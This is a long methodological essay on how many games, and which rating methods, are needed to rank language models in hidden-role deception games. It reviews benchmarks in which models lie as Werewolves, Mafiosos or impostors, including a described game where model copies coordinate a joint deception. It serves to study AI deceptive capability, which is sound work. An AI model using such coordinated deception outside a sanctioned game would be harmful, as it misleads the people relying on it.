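In the later ranking, first place leads eighth by only 71 points. If the two ratings are treated as independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 98 points, so the results don't show which of the eight models is best. Confirming first place's 25-point lead over second would take about 1,520 head-to-head games, nearly as many as the site had run for all 27 models.

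The site can still separate strong models from weak ones. The leader is 531 points ahead of last place, far more than any plausible sampling error. It can also detect some effects of reasoning, the thinking a model does before it answers. Five models appear twice, with different reasoning settings:

| Model | Settings compared | Gain from more reasoning | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
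| GPT-5 mini | Medium, low | +173 | ±112 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On, off | +139 | ±71 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium, low | +69 | ±83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Medium, low | +61 | ±78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | Medium, low | −93 | ±86 |

The gains for GPT-5 mini and Grok remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appears to play worse with more reasoning, but that result is significant only at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.03), not at the corrected threshold of 1%, so it may well be a false alarm.

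### Which claims 386 games can support

Clocktower Bench bases its ranking on 386 games. Its main result compares two flagship models released in 2026. Patel puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which corresponds to Astra winning 92% of the games between them.

How precise the ratings are depends on how many models shared those games. Each game involves two models, so there are 772 places to divide among them. Assuming that the models played equally often and that most games were fairly even, the margins would be:

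| Models | Games per model | Games per pair | Margin of error on a gap | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 97 | 14 | ±98 Elo | 140 Elo |
| 12 | 64 | 6 | ±120 Elo | 172 Elo |
| 20 | 39 | 2 | ±155 Elo | 221 Elo |

The actual schedule was uneven. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the project, describes a round-robin with extra rounds for the newer models. Astra's rating may therefore be more precise than these figures indicate, and the rating of an older model such as Opus 4.6 may be less precise. One-sided games would also widen the margins of error.

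Even allowing for all of this, the 430-point gap remains well above zero. With 12 models, the interval would be about 310 to 550 points, or an expected score for Astra of 86% to 96%. With 20 models, the lower end would still be 275 points, or 83%. A direct match between the two could also have shown which was stronger in a few games. If Astra really wins 92% of the time, it has an 81% chance of winning at least nine games out of ten, the number needed for significance.

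The 92% figure is less certain than the direction of the result. The Elo formula gives 92% for a 430-point gap, so the figure may have been calculated from the ratings rather than counted from games between the two models. If the 12 models played an even schedule, Astra and Opus 4.6 would have met about six times.

Distinguishing models with neighbouring ranks takes many more games. Blanco reports that GPT-5.4 is 580 points below Astra, which puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6. A 150-point lead corresponds to winning 70% of games. The design could detect that gap with 80% power with eight models but not with 12. Detecting a 35-point gap, which corresponds to winning 55% of games, would take 785 games between the two models, twice as many as the whole ranking used.

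Clocktower Radio ranks the same two models in the opposite order, with GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.6 by 64 points in its later ranking, with a margin of about ±88. The two rankings disagree by 214 points, more than sampling error would usually produce even if Clocktower Bench had 20 models. The sites use different software and may not use the same reasoning settings. Clocktower Radio runs GPT-5.4 at low reasoning, limits how much of the game each model can remember, and requires players to consider several explanations of what has happened. If such choices caused the disagreement, more games on either site would make its estimate more precise but would not reconcile the two rankings.

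Blanco also reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic comes from games on the good team, and that the two companies' models are almost equally good at lying. Showing that two models are equal takes more games than showing that one is far ahead. With 12 models, each would have played about 32 games on the evil team, enough to detect a difference of 35 percentage points between two models. Pooling each company's models would make smaller differences detectable, but a moderate difference in deceptive ability could easily go unnoticed.

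Patel's claim that models can now run a conspiracy doesn't depend on the ratings, because a single transcript shows that copies of Astra can plan and carry out a joint deception. In that game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil, and an evil teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and another player's power confirmed that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and the evil team won.

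Cost helps explain why rankings like this one are small. The $20,000 included building the software, so each ranked game cost at most about $52. Blanco counts 538 games on the project's website, and if the same budget paid for all of them, each cost at most about $37. At those rates, the 785 games needed to confirm a 35-point gap between two models would cost between $29,000 and $41,000. The 40,000 games needed to rank eight models spaced 5 points apart would cost $1.5 million to $2.1 million. Later games would be cheaper because the software could be reused.

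### Where the games go in larger studies

Even larger totals leave few games for each model in each role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's 2,054 seven-player games contain 14,378 seats, or about 800 for each of the 18 models. If each game has two impostors, a model plays that role, the one that tests deception, only about 228 times. That is enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points between two models, if copies of the same model don't play in the same game. A sample of this size can separate distinct groups, such as reasoning models from the rest, but it can't rank the models within a group.

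The MindGames competition had the same difficulty with many more contestants. Teams played 6,214 games of Secret Mafia, but 5,332 of these were in an open first stage, when teams could still change their agents. For the final stage, the organizers froze the agents and reset their ratings, which left 882 six-player games for 55 agents, an average of 96 seats each. The organizers required at least 50 games per agent so that the ratings would reflect enough play. With 50 games each, the design could detect a difference between two agents' win rates only if it was at least 28 percentage points. When different agents play in the same game, an agent's teammates also dilute its effect on the result.

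Many of these games also measured how well agents avoided errors, not only deception and detection. In 444 of the 882, at least one agent made an error, usually an invalid move, although the software corrected some errors without ending the game. Other errors involved a Doctor trying to protect a player who was already dead. *MINDGAMES* finds that an agent could rise in the ranking because its opponents made mistakes, and attributes much of the problem to a small number of error-prone models. Counting only the error-free games as evidence of skill would leave 438, or about 48 seats per agent. Adding more games with the same error-prone opponents would make the estimates more precise, but they would still partly reflect opponents' mistakes.

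Fu's Impostor Game is the only study in the table large enough to support a nearly complete ranking. Each model was the impostor in an average of 10,080 games, and impostor win rates ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%. If the nine models were spread evenly across that range, neighbours would be about 5 points apart. The study could detect a gap of about 2.8 points, even after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. However, it split the games across five modes, so each model was the impostor in only about 2,000 games per mode, and the smallest detectable difference within a mode is 4.4 points before any correction.

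A sample this large can also reveal effects too small to detect in the smaller tournaments. Speaking in the middle or at the end lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (95% interval 0.55 to 1.64). With 60 games per model, an effect of that size would amount to less than one game.

Fu also asks whether models that are better at detecting impostors win more, but the 90,720 games hardly help answer this. The correlation between detection accuracy and results across models was 0.61 and not significant (p = 0.17). Each model gives at most one data point, however many games it plays, and there are only nine models. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80% power would take about 19 models.

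### Do deception studies rest on a handful of runs?

Published rankings often have too few games to compare individual models. Foaster and Werewolf Arena have ten games per pair of models, and Clocktower Bench would have about six if it included 12 models. Studies with large totals can also have too few games for each comparison, as Huynh and colleagues' cooperation experiments did.

A study's size has little to do with whether it reports its uncertainty. Clocktower Radio publishes a margin of error for every rating, even for models with only 25 matches. Foaster's leaderboard lists ratings, win rates and numbers of matches but no margins of error, and Patel gives none for the 430-point gap.

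Some studies are clear counterexamples, including Costa and Vicente's Mafia study, which used 100 games per model and reference opponent. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. They used all the games to analyze what predicts a crew victory, and reported 95% intervals. Additional impostors sharply reduced the crew's chances, successful votes to eject players improved them, and the amount of discussion made little difference.

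All the players in that study were copies of one model, Llama 3.2, so its 1,100 games don't rank models. Milkowski and Weninger found that impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and seldom told outright lies, and that deception had no reliable link to winning. If a tactic had appeared in half the games, the study could have detected a difference in win rate of about 8 percentage points, but it would probably have missed a gain of 3 or 4.

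## Rating systems for team games with unequal roles

A ranking depends on both the number of games and how the evaluator turns wins and losses into ratings. Foaster's published rating for GPT-5, for example, implied a lower win rate than GPT-5 actually had. Turning results into ratings is harder for hidden-role games than for chess, because players win in teams and the two sides don't start with equal chances.

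### The Elo update

The original Elo system changes both players' ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the expected score before the game, and K sets the step size. If two models rated 1500 play each other with K = 32, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. The ratings move further when a lower-rated model beats a higher-rated one.

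The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose that A and B start with equal ratings and play twenty games. If one wins the first ten and the other wins the last ten, the winner of the last ten finishes about 130 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but not for a fixed version of a language model, whose skill doesn't change.

Playing more games doesn't cure this, because each new result keeps pushing the ratings around. For two evenly matched models that play only each other, the approximate figures are:

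| K | Standard deviation of the rating gap, however many games they play | Games that would give the same precision if all counted equally | Games needed to close half of an initial error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 76 points | 21 | 7 |
| 16 | 53 points | 42 | 15 |
| 1 | 13 points | 690 | 240 |

A thousand games rated with K = 32 therefore give about as much information about the gap as 21 games would with a better method. A smaller K makes ratings more precise but slower to adjust. Graepel and Herbrich (2006) note that Elo with a small K takes more than 100 games to reach a player's true skill, and suggest reducing K as games accumulate.

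In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed that Elo ratings can depend on the order of games. They simulated 1,000 games between two models and reshuffled them without changing any result. The better model stayed ahead when it won 60% of the time, but when the win rate was close to 50%, a single ordering could put the wrong model first, especially with a large K. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 reshuffles. This helps, but *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that the ranks of some language models could remain unstable even after many reshuffles.

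Averaging also can't remove the luck in the game results. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' simulations, A had a 51% chance of beating B, yet B was rated 20 points higher after averaging over 100 reshuffles.

### Fitting all the games at once

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by using every game together. If θ is a model's strength in log-odds, the probability that model i beats model j is

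P = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The likelihood of a set of strengths is the probability that they give to the results that actually occurred. Its logarithm is a sum over all the games, with W = 1 if i won and W = 0 if j won:

ln L = Σ [W ln P + (1 − W) ln(1 − P)]

The fitted strengths are the ones that maximize this sum. The order of the games can't affect them because a sum is the same in any order.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo is a rough version of the same calculation. To raise the likelihood, the analyst moves each rating in proportion to W − P, the S − E of the Elo update. Elo takes one such step per game and doesn't revisit earlier games, while a full fit keeps adjusting the ratings against all the games until the likelihood stops improving. The likelihood has at most one peak once the analyst sets one model's strength to zero, so two analysts with the same games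 should get the same ratings.

An unbeaten model has no finite best rating, because raising its rating always increases the likelihood of the observed results. Analysts usually add a small penalty for extreme ratings to solve this.

The fit also gives standard errors. If the likelihood falls steeply on either side of its peak, only a narrow range of ratings is consistent with the results. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe the calculation that Game Arena uses. Inverting the matrix of second derivatives gives a variance Cᵢᵢ for each model and a covariance Cᵢⱼ for each pair, and the standard error of the gap between two models is

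√(Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ)

Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts this to Elo points.

Suppose that eight evenly matched models play 100 games per pair. The games between two of them estimate their rating gap with a standard error of 35 Elo points. Fitting all the games together reduces this to 17, because both models also played the same six opponents. An analyst who sets one model's rating to zero and treats the other seven as independent will calculate a standard error of 25 points for the gap between two of those seven, instead of 17, because ignoring the covariance leaves in shared errors that should cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other.

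These formulas assume that each record is a separate game. Plomecka and colleagues report that Game Arena's scheduling software counted each game as four records in its two team games, and so overstated how many games it had saved. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to four copies of every result makes the standard errors half their true size.

### Glicko, TrueSkill and OpenSkill

Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed for chess, stores an uncertainty along with each rating. A newcomer's rating moves in larger steps than an established player's, so there is no need to choose a single K. The uncertainty shrinks as a player plays and grows while the player is inactive. That growth is reasonable for people, who get out of practice, but not for a fixed version of a language model.

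Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* extends the idea to teams. Each player has an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, which start at 25 and 8.3. A player's performance varies randomly around their skill from game to game, a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher total wins. After each game, the system raises the winners' estimated skills and lowers the losers', with larger changes for players whose ratings are more uncertain.

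Leaderboards often show μ − 3σ instead of μ, so a model can rank low just because it has played few games. In an example from Microsoft Research, a player with μ = 30 and σ = 5 has a displayed level of 15 and ranks below a player with μ = 28 and σ = 2, whose displayed level is 22.

OpenSkill is an open-source alternative to TrueSkill with simpler update formulas, and it also adds up teammates' skills. TextArena, a platform where language models play text games, uses a modified version of TrueSkill, according to its page *How We Calculate TrueSkill*.

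The full table of TrueSkill's minimum game counts from Microsoft Research includes the 12, 46 and 91 games mentioned earlier. The middle column below shows the most information that one game can supply, divided by the number of players:

| Format | Bits per player per game | Minimum games per player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 players, no teams | 2.8 | 3 |
| 8 players, no teams | 1.9 | 3 |
| 4 players, no teams | 1.1 | 5 |
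| 2 players | 0.5 | 12 |
| 4 teams of 2 | 0.57 | 10 |
| 4 teams of 4 | 0.29 | 20 |
| 2 teams of 4 | 0.125 | 46 |
| 2 teams of 8 | 0.063 | 91 |

Ranking players takes the most games when they compete in two large teams, because all the players share a single win-or-loss result. When eight players compete individually, the finishing order is one of 40,320 possibilities and gives information about every pair of players. Eight-player Werewolf has only one winning side, so it gives no more information per player than a game between two teams of four.

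The TrueSkill update shows the same effect. After a game between newcomers, the variance of each player's estimated skill falls by 25% if the game is one-on-one, by 6% with four players a side, and by 3% with eight a side.

Adding up teammates' skills works less well when they have different jobs. Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with an Elo system adapted to teams, using results from the video game Halo 2. TrueSkill made fewer wrong predictions in three of four formats, including teams of eight (38.2% against 39.5%). With teams of four, it made slightly more (35.2% against 34.9%) and was worse at identifying even matches. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that skills may not simply add up in that format, because most of those games were capture-the-flag. They also report that TrueSkill predicted the closest games better in every format.

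Unequal team sizes cause a more serious problem. If all eight Werewolf players are newcomers with μ = 25, TrueSkill adds up the six villagers' skills to 150 and the two Werewolves' to 50. Without an adjustment, it gives the village a 99.99% chance of winning. A village win then changes the ratings very little. But a Werewolf win raises each Werewolf's μ by about 10.6, five times the gain from an even game with four players a side, so the ratings would mostly show who had recently won as a Werewolf.

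### What happens when the ratings ignore roles

Even with equal team sizes, a rating system that ignores roles gives players credit for the side they were on. Under the standard rules that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested, villagers won 73.4% of games between equally skilled players. If all players had equal ratings, Elo with K = 32 would add an average of 7.5 points per game to the rating of a player on the village side and subtract 7.5 from that of a Werewolf.

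Random seating removes most of this bias. In 80 games, a model should be a Werewolf about 20 times, give or take four. Four extra Werewolf games would lower its expected win rate by 2.3 percentage points under the standard rules and by 0.7 under the adjusted ones. Both effects are smaller than the 5.6-point standard error of a win rate over 80 games. Game Arena's results are consistent with this. Its 31,472 games produced the same ranking of eight models under three methods, which were a group version of Elo, OpenSkill, and a method based on role-specific win rates, although group Elo and OpenSkill separated the top models less clearly.

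The bias becomes serious when some models play one side more often than others, and more games on the same schedule won't reduce it. An evaluator mainly interested in how well a new model lies could easily create such a schedule.

### A model with two strengths

The repair is to give each model a deception strength m and a detection strength d, and to add a term b for the role base rate. With single-model teams, when model i plays the wolves and model j plays the village:

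log-odds that the wolves win = b + mᵢ − dⱼ

Both m and d average zero across the models, so b describes a game between average teams. At a mixed table, the wolves' average m replaces mᵢ and the villagers' average d replaces dⱼ.

Suppose that b = −1, so average wolves beat an average village 27% of the time. Model A is the best liar (m = 0.6) and the worst detector (d = −0.4). C is the reverse (m = −0.6, d = 0.4), and B is average at both. The formula then gives these results:

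| Wolves | Village | Log-odds | Wolves' win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | −0.4 | 40% |
| A | C | −0.8 | 31% |
| B | A | −0.6 | 35% |
| B | C | −1.4 | 20% |
| C | A | −1.2 | 23% |
| C | B | −1.6 | 17% |

If every pair of models splits its games evenly between the two sides, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, 27 Elo points ahead of C. If A instead plays the wolves in three-quarters of its games, and every model's skill stays the same, A's expected win rate falls from 53% to 44% and the same fit ranks A last, 40 points behind C.

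The role model gives the right answer under both schedules because it compares models in the same role against the same opponent. Against B's village, A's wolves have log-odds of −0.4 and C's wolves −1.6, so A's deception strength is 1.2 higher than C's. B's wolves have log-odds of −0.6 against A's village and −1.4 against C's, so C's detection strength is 0.8 higher than A's. The average of the six log-odds is −1, which is the base rate. In real data the comparisons wouldn't agree exactly, and a maximum-likelihood fit would choose the parameter values that make the observed results most probable.

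Adding only the base rate would not be enough. With one rating per model and an even schedule, the prediction for B's wolves against A's village would be about 25%, but the true figure is 35%, because A's strong overall rating does not show how poorly it detects lies.

Rating deception and detection separately takes more games, because three models then need five free parameters instead of two. With 100 games for each of the six pairings, the standard error of the deception gap between A and B is 0.27, so the test would detect their true gap of 0.6 only about 61% of the time. If A never played on the village side, no number of games would reveal its detection strength.

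Estimating separate strengths for the Seer and the Doctor would take even more games, but the village roles seem to need different skills. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their side's results when they played the Seer. They suggest these models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

### Three strengths in Mini-Mafia

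Costa and Vicente go further with their small version of Mafia, which they call Mini-Mafia. Their formula for the log-odds of a mafia win gives each model three strengths, for deception (m), disclosure (d) and sensitivity as a villager (v):

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The derivation assumes that the result depends on m and d only through m − d, that the villager votes at random when m − d is zero, and that a villager with zero sensitivity (v = 0) also votes at random. If the log-odds are a smooth function of v and m − d, and the analyst keeps only terms up to second order, the two random-voting assumptions eliminate every term except the product of v and m − d.

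The formula has no separate term for how often each side wins. The mafia won 35.4% of all games, so the fitted ratings have to reflect the town's advantage by being generally higher for detectives than for mafiosos.

Because the formula multiplies by v, the difference between two detectives has a larger effect when the villager is more sensitive. The raw results show this. When Grok 3 Mini played the other two parts, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Claude Opus 4.1 as detective raised the town's wins from 28 to 97 out of 100. With Mistral 7B in those parts, the same change raised them from 26 to 66. The gain in log-odds was about 2.6 times as large with Grok, and the formula takes this ratio as an estimate of how much more sensitive Grok is than Mistral as a villager. The ratio is imprecise because 97 wins is so close to 100.

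Liu and colleagues use the same multiplication for human judges who compare chatbot answers. Each judge has a sensitivity, which is negative if the judge tends to prefer the weaker model. In Mini-Mafia, the villager effectively judges a debate between the mafioso and the detective.

Costa and Vicente tested ten models in 140 configurations, with 100 games in each. Each model has a strength for each of the three roles, 30 in all, and the formula uses these to predict results for all 1,000 ways of assigning models to roles. Only 28 of the strengths are free, because the scale and the zero point are arbitrary. Grok 3 Mini ranked as the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed what it knew in the opening round of 99.8% of its games. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst detective, did not reveal its role at any point in 69.9% of games.

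To check the predictions, Costa and Vicente repeatedly fitted the strengths to 112 configurations and predicted the other 28. They used the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed win rates. The formula scored 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 scored by a constant guess. The paper describes the constant guess as 50%, but the raw win counts suggest it was the average mafia win rate of 35.4%. That guess is harder to beat than 50%, which would score about 0.052, making the formula's score about 86% lower.

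A score of 0.0073 corresponds to a typical error of 8.5 percentage points. With 100 games per configuration, luck alone would produce an error of about 4.5 points, so the formula itself is typically wrong by about 7 points. For a configuration that nobody has played, the formula therefore estimates the win rate about as precisely as playing roughly 40 games would, which is useful when there are hundreds of configurations. But it is too imprecise to detect a 5-point difference, so an evaluator who needs to do that would still have to play the games.

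The largest errors occur where the formula predicts a high chance of a mafia win. This is expected because the derivation drops higher-order terms, which matter most when the gap between mafioso and detective is large. The formula is therefore least reliable for models that lie exceptionally well, which are the most important ones to measure in a safety evaluation.

The test also covers only configurations in which one model fills at least two of the three roles. The study included half of the 280 such configurations and none of the 720 with three different models, so the results don't show whether the formula works for those 720. Costa and Vicente also ranked the models by a simpler method, averaging standardized scores across five sets of opponents, and got similar rankings. That supports the fitted strengths, but both methods use the same games and the same assignments of models to roles.

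Standard Mafia would need a more complicated formula. If the mafioso killed one of the other three players at random, the detective would die in a third of games, leaving two villagers who don't know who the mafioso is. Costa and Vicente propose a formula for this case that includes each villager's ability to defend itself against an accusation, but they haven't tested it.

### Whether one number per model is enough

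Giving each model a single rating rules out cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. If C actually beats A more than half the time, no set of ratings can fit all three results.

Real contests often don't fit the model. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on eight data sets, including chess, tennis and human votes comparing chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. These results don't prove that the data contained cycles, because the model can also fail when the players have a clear order but their win rates don't follow its formula.

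Yet simple ratings predicted well. Tang and colleagues compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill with two more flexible methods that allow cycles. One gives each player several numbers, and the other uses a separate win rate for each pair of players. A simple method had the lowest prediction error on seven of the eight data sets. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where 27 types of deck had played an average of 4,626 games each. With fewer games per player, the flexible methods have too many parameters to estimate, and their sampling error outweighs the gain in realism. Most hidden-role rankings have far fewer games per model than the Hearthstone data.

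Good predictions don't guarantee a correct ranking, though. Tang and colleagues also show that Elo can put players in the wrong order when some pairs meet much more often than others, even if a true order exists and the number of games is unlimited.

One compromise is to give a model a separate rating for each type of task. *SocialGym* (2026) fits one Bradley-Terry model to all its multi-agent games and then refits it for each type of game. GPT-4o was rated 1024 on games with complete information and 1115 on hidden-role games. The overall ranking closely matched the ranking on hidden-role games, so it did not show how differently the models performed on other types of game.

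Role strengths do something similar within a single game. They explain why A's wolves might beat B's village while A's village struggles against B's wolves, which can look like inconsistent play if each model has only one rating. But additive strengths still put the models in a single order, with no true cycles, because the model with the higher m + d is always the favourite when two models play each side equally often.

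Mini-Mafia's formula can produce a cycle because it multiplies. Take three invented models, each playing either the mafioso or both town roles:

| Model | Deception (m) | Disclosure (d) | Sensitivity (v) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 1 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Z | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |

When the models play each side equally often, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each about 54% of the time. Y's villager readily follows the more convincing speaker. This hurts Y against X, whose mafioso is more convincing than Y's detective, but helps Y against Z, whose mafioso lies poorly.

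Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among the eight models in their full Werewolf data, so a single ranking may be adequate for that data. Smaller tournaments could rarely determine whether cycles exist. Confirming the cycle among X, Y and Z would take about 1,200 to 1,400 games for each pair.

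## Meta-game analysis

A single rating per model can't represent a cycle. Meta-game analysis keeps the whole table of measured win rates and treats it as a game, called the meta-game. Each player's only move is to choose a model, and the payoff is that model's measured win rate against the opponent's choice. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with poker, where an analyst can compare a few styles of play, such as aggressive and tight, without modelling every possible bet. In Werewolf, the analyst studies only the choice of model, not the accusations and votes.

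With single-model teams, an evaluator can play all 28 pairs of eight models. Mixed tables are much harder to cover because eight models can form 760,320 line-ups for eight-player Werewolf if a model can fill several seats. Game Arena's 31,472 games cover at most 4% of these. An evaluator who uses mixed tables must therefore average over line-ups before building the meta-game, which discards most of the information about who played whom.

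### Three models, three rankings

Suppose A beats B in 60% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 55%. The evaluator has run 200 games between A and B, 400 between B and C, and 40 between C and A. Three common methods then give three different rankings:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate over all games | B (63%) | A (58%) | C (28%) |
| Elo, fitted to all games at once | A | B (28 points behind A) | C (192 points behind A) |
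| Weight in the Nash equilibrium | A (62.5%) | C (25%) | B (12.5%) |

B has the best win rate because two-thirds of its games were against C, which it beats easily. Elo adjusts for opponents' strength and ranks A first, but it also predicts that A will beat C 75% of the time, when A loses most of its games against C.

The first two methods disagree only because the schedule is uneven. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that if every pair counts equally, the fitted Elo ratings reproduce each model's average win rate. With equal weights, both methods would rank B first, A second and C third.

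A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Here a strategy is to choose models A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Each model loses to one of the others, so the equilibrium has to be a mix against which all three break even. A's win rate is 10 percentage points above half against B and 5 below half against C, so A breaks even when 10b = 5c. B breaks even when 25c = 10a. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a is 5/8, b is 1/8 and c is 1/4.

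Cycles like this occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined data on two stripped-down versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the second version a 59% chance of beating the first, but it won 30% of their games.

### Nash averaging and copies of a model

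Balduzzi and colleagues propose rating each model by its average result against the equilibrium mix, a method they call Nash averaging. They measure results in log-odds, which changes the weights in the example only slightly (A's becomes 64%). If there are several equilibria, they use the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly. In the example all three models tie, because each breaks even against the mix. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the other models' ratings depend only on their results against it.

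The method's main advantage is that copies of a model don't affect the ratings. If every pair in the example plays equally often, B averages 57.5% and A averages 52.5%. If B's developer then enters two more copies of B, A's average rises to 56.3% and B's falls to 53.8%, which puts A first even though no model has changed. In the Nash equilibrium, the three copies share B's original 12.5%, and the other models' shares and all the ratings stay the same.

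Copies of a model can also distort Elo's predictions when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which model A beats model C 90% of the time. With ten copies of a third model in the pool, Elo predicts only a 63% chance that A beats C.

### alpha-Rank and voting rules

Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the equilibrium with a simulated evolutionary process. A population of players all field the same model until one of them tries another. If the new model's payoff exceeds the old one's by Δ, the probability that it takes over the population is

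(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

where m is the size of the population and α is the strength of selection. When Δ is zero, the probability is 1/m. With a large α, a better model almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does, as *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains. A model's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run.

In the example, C replaces A, B replaces C, and A replaces B, so under strong selection each model scores one-third. The size of each win makes no difference, so B's 75% against C counts the same as C's 55% against A. But alpha-Rank can handle games with many players and unequal roles, for which Nash equilibria are usually too hard to compute.

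Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which the models are candidates and each game or task is a voter. They compare nine voting rules, including three that work from head-to-head results:

- Copeland's method gives a model one point for each rival that it beats head-to-head and half a point for each tie. In the example, every model scores 1.
- Ranked Pairs accepts the head-to-head results in order of margin, starting with the largest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts B over C and A over B, then skips C over A, so the ranking is A, B, C.
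- Maximal lotteries look for a mix of candidates that no other mix beats on average. If every pair plays equally often, this gives the same weights as the Nash equilibrium above. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this rule, extended to other kinds of payoff.

All three methods rank a model first if it beats every rival head-to-head. Adding copies of a model can change the ranking under Copeland's method, while the other two are designed to prevent this.

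The best evidence that voting methods help rank players of social games comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and betrayal. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players using about 28,000 games, then used the rankings to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. Copeland's method had the lowest error, significantly lower than Elo's, but Borda, which awards points for each finishing position, did significantly worse than Elo. In Game Arena's Werewolf data, which contain no cycles, Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs produced the same order as Elo.

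### Game Arena's game of models and roles

The official Werewolf ranking in Game Arena uses a meta-game with three players. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted it from Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, who were rating chatbots on prompts submitted by users. In the original game, one player picks a prompt and the other two pick models to answer it. Game Arena replaces the prompt with a Werewolf role:

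| Player | Chooses | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model player A | A model i | v(i, r) − v(j, r) |
| Model player B | A model j | v(j, r) − v(i, r) |
| Role player | A role r | The size of the gap between v(i, r) and v(j, r) |

Here v(i, r) is model i's win rate in role r. If A wins 58% of its games as Seer and B wins 50%, the payoffs are +8 points for A, −8 for B and +8 for the role player. The role player therefore does best by picking the roles in which the two models' win rates differ most.

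A Nash equilibrium is poorly suited to this game. A game with three players whose payoffs don't sum to zero can have many equilibria, and finding even one can be computationally hard. Liu, Gemp and colleagues compare the problem to choosing a side of the road to drive on, where either side works but nothing in the game determines which to use. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that a Nash equilibrium might put all its weight on a single role, so that noise in that role's results would determine the ranking.

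Game Arena rates models using the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. A hypothetical mediator draws two models and a role from a known distribution and privately tells each player what to pick. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so exactly one has the highest entropy. A model's rating is its average result over opponents and roles drawn from that distribution.

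To account for noise before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat each win rate as a bell curve. They then replace the gap between two models with the probability that a draw from the first model's curve exceeds a draw from the second's. The noisier the estimates, the closer this probability is to 50%.

The width of the curves determines how much this softens the results. The published formula for the width, √(v(1 − v)), is the standard deviation of a single game, so it doesn't shrink as games accumulate. Each model should have been the Seer in about 3,900 games. For a 2-point gap between two Seers, the formula gives a probability of 51%, whereas using the standard error of each win rate would give 96%. If the software follows the published formula, it compresses all gaps by a similar factor, whether they come from forty games or four thousand, and does little to reduce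 the weight of poorly measured roles.

Game Arena's published payoffs also omit a penalty from the original method, in which Liu, Gemp and colleagues give one model player a payoff of −1 for choosing the same model as the other. Without this penalty, if one model has the highest win rate in every role, both model players will always choose it, and the gap is zero whichever role the role player picks. The highest-entropy solution then gives all four roles equal weight.

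Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped its side in every role, but its Game Arena rating is almost exactly zero (0.10%, with a 95% interval of −0.01% to 0.21%), possibly because it is measured mainly against itself. When roles are weighted equally, performance as the Seer counts as much as performance as a Villager, although a model plays Villager four times as often.

Measuring the best model against itself also helps explain why Game Arena's equilibrium ratings have narrower intervals than its Elo ratings. The gaps between models are a fairer comparison. The margins below treat the errors in the two ratings as independent:

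| Gap | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First to second place | 0.46 ± 0.33 points | 27 ± 11 points |
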